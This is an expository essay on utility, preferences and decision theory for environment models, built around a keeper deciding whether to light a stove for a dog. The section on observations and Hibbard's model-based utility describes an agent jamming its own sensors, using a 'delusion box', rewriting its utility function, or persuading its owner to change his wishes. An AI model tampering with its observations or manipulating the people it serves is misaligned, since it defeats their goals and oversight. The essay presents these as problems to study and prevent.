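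Scoring each step works better if the score takes the action into account. In *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024) attach moral worth to each transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. The builder lists moral values and marks each as positive, negative or neutral for the agent. Each transition then promotes a value, demotes it or has no effect on it. Promoting a negative value, such as greed, counts as causing harm, and demoting it later counts as repairing that harm.

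An agent in this model first looks for the policies that do least harm, and chooses among those the ones that do most good. To compare harm, it minimises

harm caused − harm repaired + ε × harm repaired

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Stojanovski and colleagues illustrate this with three policies, named by colour, that all lead from the same starting state to the same final state in three steps. With ε = 0.1, they compare as follows:

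| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2.0 |

A ranking of final states would tie all three. Without the last term in the formula, the blue and green policies would also tie, because the green policy repairs one of the two harms it causes. That term keeps an agent from treating harm followed by repair as equivalent to no harm.

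This model can easily express the owner's wish. Suppose lighting the stove without asking promotes the negative value "disregard", and each night the dog spends in the cold promotes "suffering". If the keeper asks and lights the stove at once, the expected harm is 0.17, the expected number of cold nights. If she lights it at once without asking, the disregard raises the expected harm to 1.17.

However, Stojanovski and colleagues leave weighting the values by importance for later work, so one failure to ask counts as much as a night in the cold. If the keeper waits a night and then lights the stove without asking if the hut is still cold, the expected harm is 0.77 + 0.70 = 1.47. Never lighting it scores better, at 1.19, though it leaves the dog with two cold nights in almost half of cases. Most people who care about the dog would weight the values differently. Two cold nights also count twice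 as much as one, which does not match the dog's utilities.

### How an outcome comes about

Economists and philosophers have reached similar conclusions by asking what an "outcome" should include. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes culmination outcomes, which are end results alone, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include the process of choice that led to them. In his example, a guest at a garden party can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she wouldn't rush to take it herself. She ends up in the same chair either way, so her preference depends on who chose it.

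In an environment model, the final state is a culmination outcome and the history is close to a comprehensive one. Whether the history is comprehensive enough depends on how the model is built. In another of Sen's examples, a diner leaves the last apple in a bowl but would have taken an apple if there had been two, because she cares about the alternatives as well as the action. A history shows the alternatives only if the state determines which actions are available, as it does in the hut. A keeper who waits with a match in her pocket is in a different state from one who waits because she has no match, so the owner of a shivering dog can rank the two histories differently.

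Sen's second reason why the act of choosing matters is that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. The keeper may not have decided how a night in the cold compares with annoying the owner by the time evening comes and she has to choose. Sen asks her to choose an option to which no available option is preferred. This is less demanding than choosing one that is at least as good as every other, which may not exist when some pairs remain unranked. Unranked pairs are more common among longer histories, because longer histories differ in more ways.

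### Why a coin toss might matter

Suppose two owners each want the only place in the hut for their dog, and their claims are equally strong. The keeper may think it equally good for either dog to have the place, but still think it better to toss a coin than simply to choose one. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case like this against the economist John Harsanyi, who applied expected utility theory to choices for a whole society. If each final state has a utility of 5, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5, so it can't be better than choosing either dog.

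Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, follows a similar case through time. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother again faces the choice between giving Abigail the treat and tossing a coin for it, and that she said she preferred to toss. If she considers only what lies ahead, she should toss again. The loser of that toss can then repeat the argument, so the mother seems unable to carry out her plan.

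The natural answer is that Benjamin has already had his chance. The argument against the mother depends on what decision theorists call consequentialism, which here means that a person should ignore the past when deciding what to do next. In a passage quoted in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina objects that this principle is a version of the disputed assumption, separability, applied over time. Separability means that the value of one possible result doesn't depend on what else might have happened. Someone who thinks fairness depends on both children having had a chance already rejects separability.

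A ranking of histories can represent the mother's preferences without giving up expected utility. The builder includes the toss as an action and assigns, say, 5 to giving either child the treat outright, 6 to tossing once and giving it to the winner, and 5 to any history with a second toss. The mother then prefers tossing once to choosing a child. If the coin lands in Abigail's favour, giving her the treat is worth 6 and tossing again is worth 5, so the mother keeps to her plan.

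This only works if the toss is an event in the history. Suppose the builder leaves it out and gives the mother a random policy that hands the treat to each child with probability 0.5. Then the only histories are "give it to Abigail" and "give it to Benjamin". The random policy's expected utility is the average of theirs, so it can't exceed the better of the two. A history also doesn't include how likely its events were. If the coin favoured Abigail nine times out of ten, the 6 would probably be too high, and the builder would have to lower it by hand.

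Machina himself keeps the outcomes as they are and gives up expected utility, so that preferences can depend directly on the probabilities. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends a related view against the charge that people with such preferences end up badly off by their own standards. If the mother values a fair chance for its own sake, then giving her children one is among her aims, and a critic who counts only who receives the treat is not judging her by her own standards. For a builder who wants to calculate policies by expected utility, it is usually easier to put the toss into the history.

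### When two outcomes count as different

The treatment of the coin relies on counting "Abigail gets the treat after a toss" and "Abigail gets the treat outright" as different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome asks in *Weighing Goods* (1991) when we may draw such distinctions. One of his examples is Maurice, who is choosing how to spend a holiday. Between Rome and mountaineering, he prefers Rome, because mountains frighten him. Between Rome and staying at home, he prefers home, because sightseeing bores him. But between home and mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

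These preferences form a circle, with home above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home. They violate transitivity, the requirement that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. Maurice can reply that staying home is two different outcomes, because it is cowardly after turning down the mountains but not after turning down Rome. He can then rank the four outcomes without a circle, from best to worst: home after turning down Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after turning down the mountains.

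The reply is reasonable, but anyone with circular preferences could divide the outcomes in the same way until the circle disappeared, and transitivity would then rule nothing out. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, while the day of the week on which Maurice chooses normally isn't. Applying this rule requires judging which preferences are rational in themselves, as well as whether they fit together. Broome uses this requirement to argue against a moderate view, inspired by David Hume, that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable.

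*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that Broome's argument doesn't refute this view. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the agent. On this reply, if cowardice matters to Maurice, the three-outcome description was wrong and his preferences were never circular.

The builder of an environment model answers Broome's question when she decides what the states and actions record. She splits "light" according to whether the keeper asks, and leaves out which hand holds the match. If the model is meant to predict the keeper's choices or find the best policy by the keeper's standards, it should include whatever the keeper cares about, as the reply to Broome suggests. If it is meant to show whether the keeper's preferences are reasonable, the builder needs something like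 Broome's rule, because otherwise the keeper can defend any choice by adding a distinction. For the dog's utility function, the builder needs only the differences that matter to the dog, so she can leave out whether the keeper asks.

### The world's history and the agent's observations

All these preferences are over environment histories, which include states that the agent may never see. A designer might instead define an artificial agent's utility over its interaction history, because the agent has no other information. But if its utility depends only on what it observes, the agent may get higher utility by corrupting its observations than by improving the world.

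Suppose the keeper learns about the hut only from an accurate display that reads "warm" or "cold", and she values only the number of nights it reads "warm". If she lights the stove at once, she can expect 2 × 0.90 + 0.03 = 1.83 warm readings. If she spends the first evening jamming the display so that it always reads "warm", she gets 2 for certain. She should therefore jam it, although this does not help the dog.

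*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) takes up a more general version of this problem from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its own observations. Suppose the agent's utility is an observed reward of at most 1 per step, and it estimates that the box exists with probability P. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P, since the agent can give itself the full reward if the box exists. If the agent could get 0.8 without using the box in a world where it exists, leaving the box alone gives an expected reward of at most 0.8P + (1 − P). Using the box is then better whenever P is above about 0.83. The agent can become nearly certain that the box exists by exploring, and it will then use the box.

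Hibbard's remedy has two steps. The agent first uses its actions and observations to learn a model of the environment, and then calculates utility from the states in that model. If h is the interaction history, q is the learned model and z is a possible history of the model's internal states, the utility of h is:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

The agent weights the utility of each possible sequence of hidden states by the probability of that sequence, given everything the agent has done and seen. The actions matter because a keeper who jammed the display knows that "warm" is no longer evidence about the hut. If she jams it on the first evening and lights the stove on the second, the dog fares just as it does when she waits a night, so the formula gives 8.04 whatever the display reads. Lighting the stove at once gives 9.24, so she leaves the display alone.

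Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his own dogs. He can't see them while he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen because he can't hear them, and he judges that they are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs in his mental model, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model inaccurate. Watching a film doesn't make it inaccurate, because he knows the film is make-believe.

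Hibbard supports the proposal with two small artificial environments. In one, an agent earns 1 at each step if its action matches a hidden variable. It can work out the hidden variable from two others that it observes, but there is a 1% chance at each step that the pattern will change unpredictably. The agent can also overwrite what it observes. Hibbard proves that it won't, because it would stop noticing the changes and its guesses would become less accurate. In the other environment, an agent has to predict a value that stays the same for four steps and is then chosen at random. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it earns an average of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that overwrites its observations.

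These results assume that the agent learns a sufficiently accurate model, and Hibbard includes a training period for this before the utility function takes effect. No known method always finds the most probable model, so in practice the agent would have to use an approximation. The results also assume that the designer can describe what the agent should care about before anyone knows what the learned model will look like. An instruction such as "keep John Smith healthy" works only if something in the model matches John Smith and his health. Hibbard accepts that there may be no match, or several, and that the method can't work in an environment the designer knows nothing about.

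The agents in Hibbard's examples have a reason to keep watching only because their environments are partly random. In a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking. It would gain nothing from corrupting its observations, but might lose nothing either. Hibbard gives two examples but no general proof, so agents in other environments might have no incentive to observe accurately.

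An agent might also rewrite its utility function to value its observations instead. Hibbard proves that it won't if the agent discounts future utility at a constant rate, the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The proof relies on the agent judging any change by its present utility function. By that standard, a future self that was satisfied with a jammed display would do a poor job of looking after the dog.

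Defining utility over modelled states does not prevent a different kind of corruption, in which the agent changes the people whose wishes it is supposed to serve. If the keeper's utility depends on whether the owner is satisfied, she might raise it by persuading him that he never wanted to be asked. He would really be satisfied, and her model of his satisfaction would be accurate. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that the owner's wishes before the persuasion would still count. The builder then has to decide which time to use, and an early date would also disregard any change of mind the owner had good reasons for.

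## Turning preferences into a utility function

Comparing the keeper's policies requires ranking lotteries over histories as well as the histories themselves, and there are infinitely many lotteries. If this ranking meets the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, one number for each history is enough to reproduce the entire ranking.

The theorem applies to a builder's judgement of what is good for the dog as well as to an agent's own preferences. Only the number of cold nights matters to the dog, so we need to consider just three cases: two warm nights, one cold night and two cold nights.

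### The four axioms

Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other. A builder who accepts it must be able to compare a guaranteed single cold night with a 10% chance of two cold nights and a 90% chance of two warm ones. She can call either one better or call them equally good, but she can't decline to compare them.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences like Maurice's about holidays. If lighting the stove at once is at least as good for the dog as waiting a night, and waiting a night is at least as good as never lighting it, then lighting it at once is at least as good as never lighting it.

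Continuity means that no result is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Two warm nights are better for the dog than one cold night, and one cold night is better than two cold nights. If the risk of two cold nights is small enough, perhaps one in a million, continuity requires taking that risk to get two warm nights rather than accepting one cold night for certain. Somebody who would refuse every such risk, however small, violates the axiom.

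Independence is the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any probability a greater than 0:

p is at least as good as q if and only if ap + (1 − a)r is at least as good as aq + (1 − a)r

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the dog's owner will collect it before the first evening and keep it warm at home for both nights. The keeper's decision then has a 60% chance of affecting the dog. If lighting the stove at once is better than waiting when the dog is certain to stay, independence implies that lighting it at once is still better when the dog may leave.

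### The theorem and its proof

A ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries p and q:

p is at least as good as q if and only if Σ p(h)u(h) ≥ Σ q(h)u(h)

Here p(h) is the probability of history h under p, so each sum is an expected utility. The function u is unique except for its scale and zero point. Another function represents the same ranking if and only if it equals au + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number.

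MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* proves this by comparing every lottery with a set of reference lotteries. Each reference lottery gives some chance of the best history and otherwise gives the worst. The proof has five main steps:

1. There are finitely many histories, so completeness and transitivity guarantee a best one and a worst one. For the dog, these are two warm nights and two cold nights. If the best and worst were equally good, so would everything else be, and a function that gave every history 0 would do.
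2. Independence implies that a reference lottery with a higher chance of the best history is always better.
3. Continuity implies that every lottery is exactly as good as some reference lottery. Step 2 implies that there is only one. Its chance of the best history becomes the lottery's utility, a number between 0 and 1.
4. One lottery is therefore at least as good as another exactly when its utility is at least as high.
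5. Independence lets us replace each history in a lottery with the reference lottery that is equally good. Only the best and worst histories then remain, and the total chance of the best one is the average of the histories' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

This shows that the axioms are enough for a utility function to exist. The converse is easier, because any ranking by weighted averages is complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing in the same third lottery adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* divides the argument into existence, uniqueness and this converse. Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives the existence and uniqueness proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step.

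### The dog's utility function

To build the dog's utility function, the builder can choose the two ends of the scale freely, provided that the better history gets the higher number. Suppose she gives two warm nights 0 and two cold nights −4. She then has to decide what risk of two cold nights, with two warm nights otherwise, would be exactly as good for the dog as one cold night for certain. If she settles on 25%, the utility of one cold night is:

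0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) = −1

Both (cold, warm) and (warm, cold) get −1, although the second can't happen in this hut. The builder picked the earlier figures of 10, 8 and 0 without asking this question, but they imply a different answer to it, a risk of 20%, since 0.8 × 10 = 8.

When the keeper waits a night and then lights the stove if the hut is still cold, the dog's expected utility is 0.30 × 0 + 0.63 × (−1) + 0.07 × (−4) = −0.91. The table also lists each policy's expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1, which the builder gets by adding 4 to every utility and dividing the sum by 4.

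| Policy | Dog's expected utility, scale from −4 to 0 | Dog's expected utility, scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Light at once | −0.31 | 0.9225 |
| Wait, then light if still cold | −0.91 | 0.7725 |
| Never light | −2.17 | 0.4575 |

Changing the scale does not affect any choice, but it makes the figures easier to interpret, because they are now the chances in the reference lotteries from the proof. Waiting a night is exactly as good for the dog as a 77.25% chance of two warm nights and a 22.75% chance of two cold ones.

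### What the numbers measure

As in the umbrella example, the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose the builder changes the utility of one cold night from −1 to −3 and keeps the ends of the scale fixed. The histories keep their order, and so do the keeper's three policies, with expected utilities of −0.37, −2.17 and −2.59. Any utilities that are higher for fewer cold nights would rank these policies the same way.

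Other choices do depend on the gaps. Suppose the hut is unavailable and the keeper has to choose between two kennels. One is certain to be warm on just one of the two nights. The other has a heater that is equally likely to work on both nights or on neither, which gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−4) = −2. The first kennel is better for the dog if one cold night is worth −1, but the kennel with the heater is better if one cold night is worth −3.

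The numbers also give a fixed rate of exchange between probabilities. When one cold night is worth −1, a second cold night is three times as bad for the dog as the first. Moving 4 percentage points of probability from two cold nights to one is therefore worth as much as moving 3 points from two cold nights to two warm ones. This rate doesn't depend on the initial probabilities. On a graph of the two probabilities, equally good lotteries lie on a straight line, and the lines for different levels of utility are parallel.

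"Three times as much" may not also describe the dog's suffering, because the builder got the figure by comparing risks and it may partly reflect her caution. Another builder might agree with her about how unpleasant each night is, but be more reluctant to gamble with an animal that can't consent. If that builder would accept only a 15% risk of two cold nights in place of one for certain, the utility of one cold night would be −0.6, which the axioms also allow.

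### Adding two patients' utilities

Suppose the dog's owner also owns the hut, and he cares only whether the match is still unused at the end. His utility is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, so his expected utility is the probability that the match stays unused.

| Policy | Dog | Owner | Dog + owner | Dog + 3 × owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light at once | −0.31 | 0 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Wait, then light if still cold | −0.91 | 0.30 | −0.61 | −0.01 |
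| Never light | −2.17 | 1 | −1.17 | 0.83 |

Lighting the stove at once has the highest total when the two utilities are added. But utilities of 3 and 0 represent the owner's preferences just as well as 1 and 0, and with 3 and 0, never lighting it has the highest total. Under the theorem, the builder can stretch each scale as she likes, so the numbers don't show how much a saved match matters compared with a cold dog.

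For the hut, putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 treats a saved match as equal in importance to the whole difference between two warm nights and two cold ones, so the scale is less neutral than it looks. It gives totals of 0.92 for lighting the stove at once, 1.07 for waiting a night and 1.46 for never lighting it.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a weighted sum is the only possible form for an overall utility. His theorem concerns a group of individuals, who here are the dog and the owner, and an overall ranking, such as that of a keeper who cares about both. All the rankings have to satisfy the four axioms. The overall ranking also has to respect the others: if a lottery is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. The overall utility is then:

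overall utility = w₁ × dog's utility + w₂ × owner's utility + a constant

with both weights above zero. If two lotteries give the dog the same expected utility and also give the owner the same expected utility, they must be equally good overall, so the overall utility depends only on those two numbers. All three utilities also average in the same way when we mix lotteries, and the only functions of two numbers that fit this requirement are weighted sums plus a constant. Diamond's coin-toss case was an objection to requiring independence of the overall ranking.

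Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the weights. A keeper can weight the dog and the owner equally, or give the owner three times the dog's weight, and satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions either way. Tripling the owner's utilities and dividing the owner's weight by 3 leaves the overall ranking unchanged, so a weight has no meaning until somebody has chosen the utility scales.

Harsanyi thought an observer could compare individuals' welfare by imagining an equal chance of being each of them. But she then has to judge whether it is worse to be a dog on a cold night or a man who has lost a match, which is the comparison she was trying to make. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes a long-running dispute over whether utility measures welfare that we can compare across people or only represents each person's own ranking. If it only represents rankings,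 a sum of utilities is meaningless until someone specifies how to compare one individual's utility with another's.

A builder can at least state the comparison in ordinary terms. On the table's scales, giving each a weight of 1 makes saving the match as important as sparing the dog one cold night. Never lighting the stove is the best policy only when the owner's weight is more than 1.86 times the dog's. Anyone who thinks a match matters less than a cold night can therefore recommend lighting the stove at once without choosing exact weights.

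### Preferences with gaps

Decision theorists doubt the completeness axiom more often than any other. According to *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026), even Robert Aumann, who helped develop utility theory, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

Suppose the keeper can leave the dog alone in a warm hut or keep it company in a cold one, and can't say which is better for it. She might judge them equally good, or she might have no ranking of them at all. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) describes how to tell these cases apart by slightly improving one option. If the two were equally good, adding a biscuit to the warm hut would make it better than the cold one. If she still can't rank them, her preferences are incomplete.

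A single utility function can't represent preferences that leave some options unranked. The keeper ranks the warm hut with a biscuit above the warm hut without one, but can't rank either against the cold hut with company. If we treated "can't rank" as "equally good", all three would have the same utility, which contradicts the keeper's preference for the warm hut with a biscuit over the one without.

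Incomplete preferences seem to be common. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found them, and argue that they often arise because people hold several kinds of value with no common measure. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The way researchers collect data can hide this incompleteness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the preference data used to train AI systems because people generally have to pick one of two answers and can't report that the two are incomparable.

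Hibbard defends completeness on practical grounds, arguing that incomplete preferences don't support choosing a most preferred outcome. That is sometimes true, but a builder can often manage with a set of utility functions. The builder counts one lottery as at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees. Suppose she can't decide whether one cold night should have a utility of −1 or −3, so she keeps a function for each value. The functions disagree about the two kennels, so she leaves the kennels unranked. But lighting the stove at once is the best of the keeper's three policies under both functions, so she can still recommend it.

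### Whether gaps are costly

A more ambitious defence of completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can lose things it values. The usual argument is a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves somebody worse off by their own standards. Suppose the keeper has a warm hut and a biscuit for the dog. Somebody offers her a cold hut with company instead, and she accepts because she has no preference against it. They then offer the warm hut without the biscuit, and she accepts for the same reason. The dog is now back in the warm hut but has lost its biscuit.

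Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that the agent's preferences permit these trades but don't require them. She can adopt the policy of never choosing anything she ranks below an option she has already turned down. After giving up the warm hut with a biscuit, she won't accept the warm hut without one, so she keeps the cold hut with company. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't rank the warm hut without a biscuit above the cold hut with company. Thornley proves that this policy protects an agent from every money pump of this kind without requiring it to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what trades are coming and that it can predict its own later choices.

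Johan Gustafsson has constructed a version in which the agent's preferences do compel the losing trades. Thornley explains in a footnote that it relies on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on options that are no longer available. Benjamin relied on much the same idea when he argued that his mother should toss the coin again. Anyone who thinks his mother may keep to her plan has a reason to let the keeper remember the biscuit.

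Thornley's title refers to a claim made by many writers on AI safety. They have held that, according to certain theorems, an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than another in some respect it cares about and better in none. They have used this to argue that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Thornley points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention such strategies. The complete class theorem, which they also cite, does concern such strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

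A commenter objected that all theorems have assumptions and proved a small theorem about agents that can't be money-pumped. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only circular preferences. By the end, they agreed that no theorem derives expected utility from avoiding money pumps alone, and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had claimed otherwise.

Wentworth and Lorell instead argue, in *Why Not Subagents?*, that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to fill them in advance. In their example, John and David share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a single agent, the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but it has gaps because John blocks a trade of mushroom for anchovy and David blocks a trade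 of anchovy for pepperoni.

John and David would both gain from a contract in which each gives up one objection with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the only overall change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell make this argument informally and note that it may fail if John and David expect different trades.

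The example shows that refusing every trade that somebody objects to can leave an agent worse off. But an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to behave like this, and Thornley replies that they consider only this one short-sighted rule. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) studies a rule for agents that look ahead. The agent chooses among the plans its preferences allow, excluding any that it previously ranked below another of these plans. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never follows a plan that it considers worse than another it could have followed, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

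Petersen argues that an agent following this rule would not gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. In Petersen's example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. Petersen also proves that if agents don't know in advance what choices they will face, some gaps in their preferences remain however many choices they make.

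These replies make it hard to maintain that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid losses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and conclude that rationality doesn't require completeness. They report that many decision theorists ask only that any gaps in the preferences could be filled without breaking the other axioms. The pair of functions for the dog passes this test, since either one would fill the gap.

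### Doubts about independence

The mother who tosses a coin for one treat seems to violate independence, but a builder can avoid the conflict by including the toss in the history. Other cases concern risk itself, including a kind that the economist Maurice Allais drew attention to in 1953. For example, a keeper might rather give the dog one cold night for certain than accept an 80% chance of two warm nights and a 20% chance of two cold ones, because she wants to be sure that it never has two cold nights.

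Now suppose there is a 75% chance that snow will block the road. If it does, she can't reach the hut, and the dog will be cold on both nights whatever she decides. Her safe option becomes a 25% chance of only one cold night, and her risky option becomes a 20% chance of two warm nights. These chances look similar, so she may well now prefer the risky option. This reversal violates independence, because the only change is that both options are mixed with the same 75% chance of two cold nights.

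MIT OpenCourseWare treats independence as a requirement not to change one's mind. If this keeper plans before she knows whether the road is clear, she chooses the risky option. If the road turns out to be clear, she faces her original choice and wants to switch to the safe option. Suppose she starts with the safe option. She might give up a match to swap it for the risky one before the news, and another to swap back if the road is clear. Whether or not it is clear, she would have done better to make no swaps.

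She can avoid this by keeping to her plan, as the mother does, which critics of independence consider perfectly sensible. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for independence assume completeness, so they don't work against someone who rejects that axiom. The keeper might also say that gambling with the dog's comfort is bad in itself, in which case the builder should record the gamble in the history.

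Independence is easier to accept for the dog's own utility function. The dog doesn't know that anyone took a risk, and what might have happened doesn't make its nights colder. If one cold night counts as −1, the gamble is worth −0.8, so it is slightly better for the dog both before and after the news about the road. The keeper's caution is a fact about her own preferences, so if the builder includes it anywhere, it should be in the keeper's utility function.

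### Best policies without expected utility

A ranking that violates some of the axioms may still be enough to choose a policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues study when an optimal policy exists, given only a ranking of lotteries over histories. They call a policy optimal if, after every history that can occur, it leads to a lottery at least as good as the one any other policy would lead to from that point. Their model has finitely many actions, observations and steps.

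Completeness and transitivity are not enough. In one counterexample, an agent can take a certain action or avoid it. Taking the action is good if every history still possible begins with a particular first step, and bad otherwise. At the start, other first steps are possible, so the best plan is never to take the action. But if that first step occurs, only histories that begin with it remain and taking the action becomes better, so no policy is best both at the start and after that step.

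An optimal policy does exist, even without continuity, if the ranking of lotteries over histories that can occur is also "consistent". Consistency means that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when we mix both with the same third lottery. This is weaker than independence, because mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie but never reverse it.

The agent can find an optimal policy by working backwards from the last decision, as in Bellman's method. The last decision here comes on the second evening, if the hut is cold and the keeper still has her match. With the dog's utilities, lighting the stove then gives 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−4) = −1.3, and waiting gives 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−4) = −3.1, so she should light it. On the first evening, lighting the stove gives −0.31, and waiting and then doing what is best gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1.3) = −0.91, so she should light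 it at once. The same steps work with a consistent ranking in place of the numbers.

Colaço Carr and colleagues give two examples of rankings that have optimal policies but can't be represented by expected utility. One involves an unacceptable risk. Suppose two cold nights would kill the dog, and the keeper ranks any lottery that carries this risk below any that doesn't. She ranks the risky lotteries only by the size of the risk, and the others by expected utility. She prefers two warm nights to one cold night when both are certain. But if each comes with a 7% chance of two cold nights, she ranks them equally, which violates independence. Every lottery still has a number under this ranking, but the number isn't an expected utility. The keeper ranks lighting the stove at once and waiting a night equally, since both carry a 7% risk.

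In the other example, the keeper considers the dog first and uses the match only to break ties. She lights the stove if the hut is cold, because that raises the dog's expected utility. If the hut is warm and she still has the match, she saves it, because the dog is warm either way. Her preferences violate continuity. A utility function that added a small amount for the match would lead to the same actions in the hut. But no such function would represent her preferences over all lotteries, because however little the match was worth, it would outweigh a sufficiently small risk of a cold night.

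Both examples satisfy completeness. Without it, there may be no policy that is at least as good as every other. If the builder refuses to weigh the dog against the owner, she can't rank lighting the stove at once against never lighting it, because the dog does better under one and the owner under the other. She can still rule out waiting a night first, because choosing randomly between the other two policies can be better for the dog and equally good for the owner. If the keeper makes that choice before the first evening, with a 70% chance of lighting the stove at once and a 30% chance of never lighting it, the owner's expected utility is 0.30, the same as with waiting a night, while the dog's is about −0.87 instead of −0.91.

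## When a history's utility is a sum of rewards

A builder can easily assign a utility to every history of a two-night stay, but not to every history of a much longer one. The lamb's shed has ten histories over two nights and about 8.5 quadrillion over thirty. Modellers usually avoid listing them by giving each step a reward and adding up the rewards. This works for some utility functions, but not for the dog's unless the builder changes something else in the model.

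### Planning one step at a time

Suppose the keeper's hut holds a dog for which every cold night is equally bad, so a cold night has a reward of −1 and a warm night 0. On the second evening the keeper can ignore how the first night went, because nothing she does will change its reward. If the hut is cold and she has her match, the expected reward is −0.1 if she lights the stove and −0.7 if she waits, so she should light it. If the hut is cold and she has no match, she can only wait, and the expected reward is −0.7. If the hut is warm, the expected reward is 0.

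These figures are the values of the states on the second evening. On the first evening, she adds the reward for the coming night to the value of the state it leads to:

light: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.7) = −0.17

wait: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1 − 0.1) = −0.77

She should therefore light the stove at once. Russell and Song, in *Markov Decision Processes*, a set of university course slides, give the general rule, which is known as the Bellman equation. If V(s) is the value of state s when the agent always acts in the best way, then:

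V(s) = the highest value, over the available actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, R is the reward for the step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In the example γ is 1.

The work now grows with the number of states instead of the number of histories. The lamb's shed has two states each evening, so a plan for thirty nights takes at most 60 of these calculations.

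Planning backwards also works when each whole history has its own utility, but the keeper then has to repeat each evening's calculation for every history that could have led to it. The economist David Kreps studied decision problems with utilities of this general kind in 1977. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, lists his work among several economic theories of sequential choice that do not assume an additive utility.

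### From stationary preferences to discounted sums

The textbook argument for adding rewards starts from a condition called stationarity. Preferences over sequences of rewards are stationary if putting the same first reward in front of two sequences never changes which is better. For any reward r:

(a₁, a₂, …) is better than (b₁, b₂, …) if and only if (r, a₁, a₂, …) is better than (r, b₁, b₂, …)

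According to Russell and Song, stationary preferences leave only one way to define the utility of a sequence:

u(r₀, r₁, r₂, …) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The powers of γ are easiest to explain if we assume that utility is a weighted sum. Suppose a reward of 9 tonight is exactly as good as a reward of 10 tomorrow. Tomorrow's weight must be 0.9 times tonight's. If we add the same night before both options, stationarity implies that 9 tomorrow is exactly as good as 10 the night after, so the third weight is 0.9 times the second. Repeating this gives weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on.

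People's preferences often lack this consistency. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days. After 100 days, the same person may prefer $100 immediately to $110 a day later, and no fixed discount factor can produce both choices.

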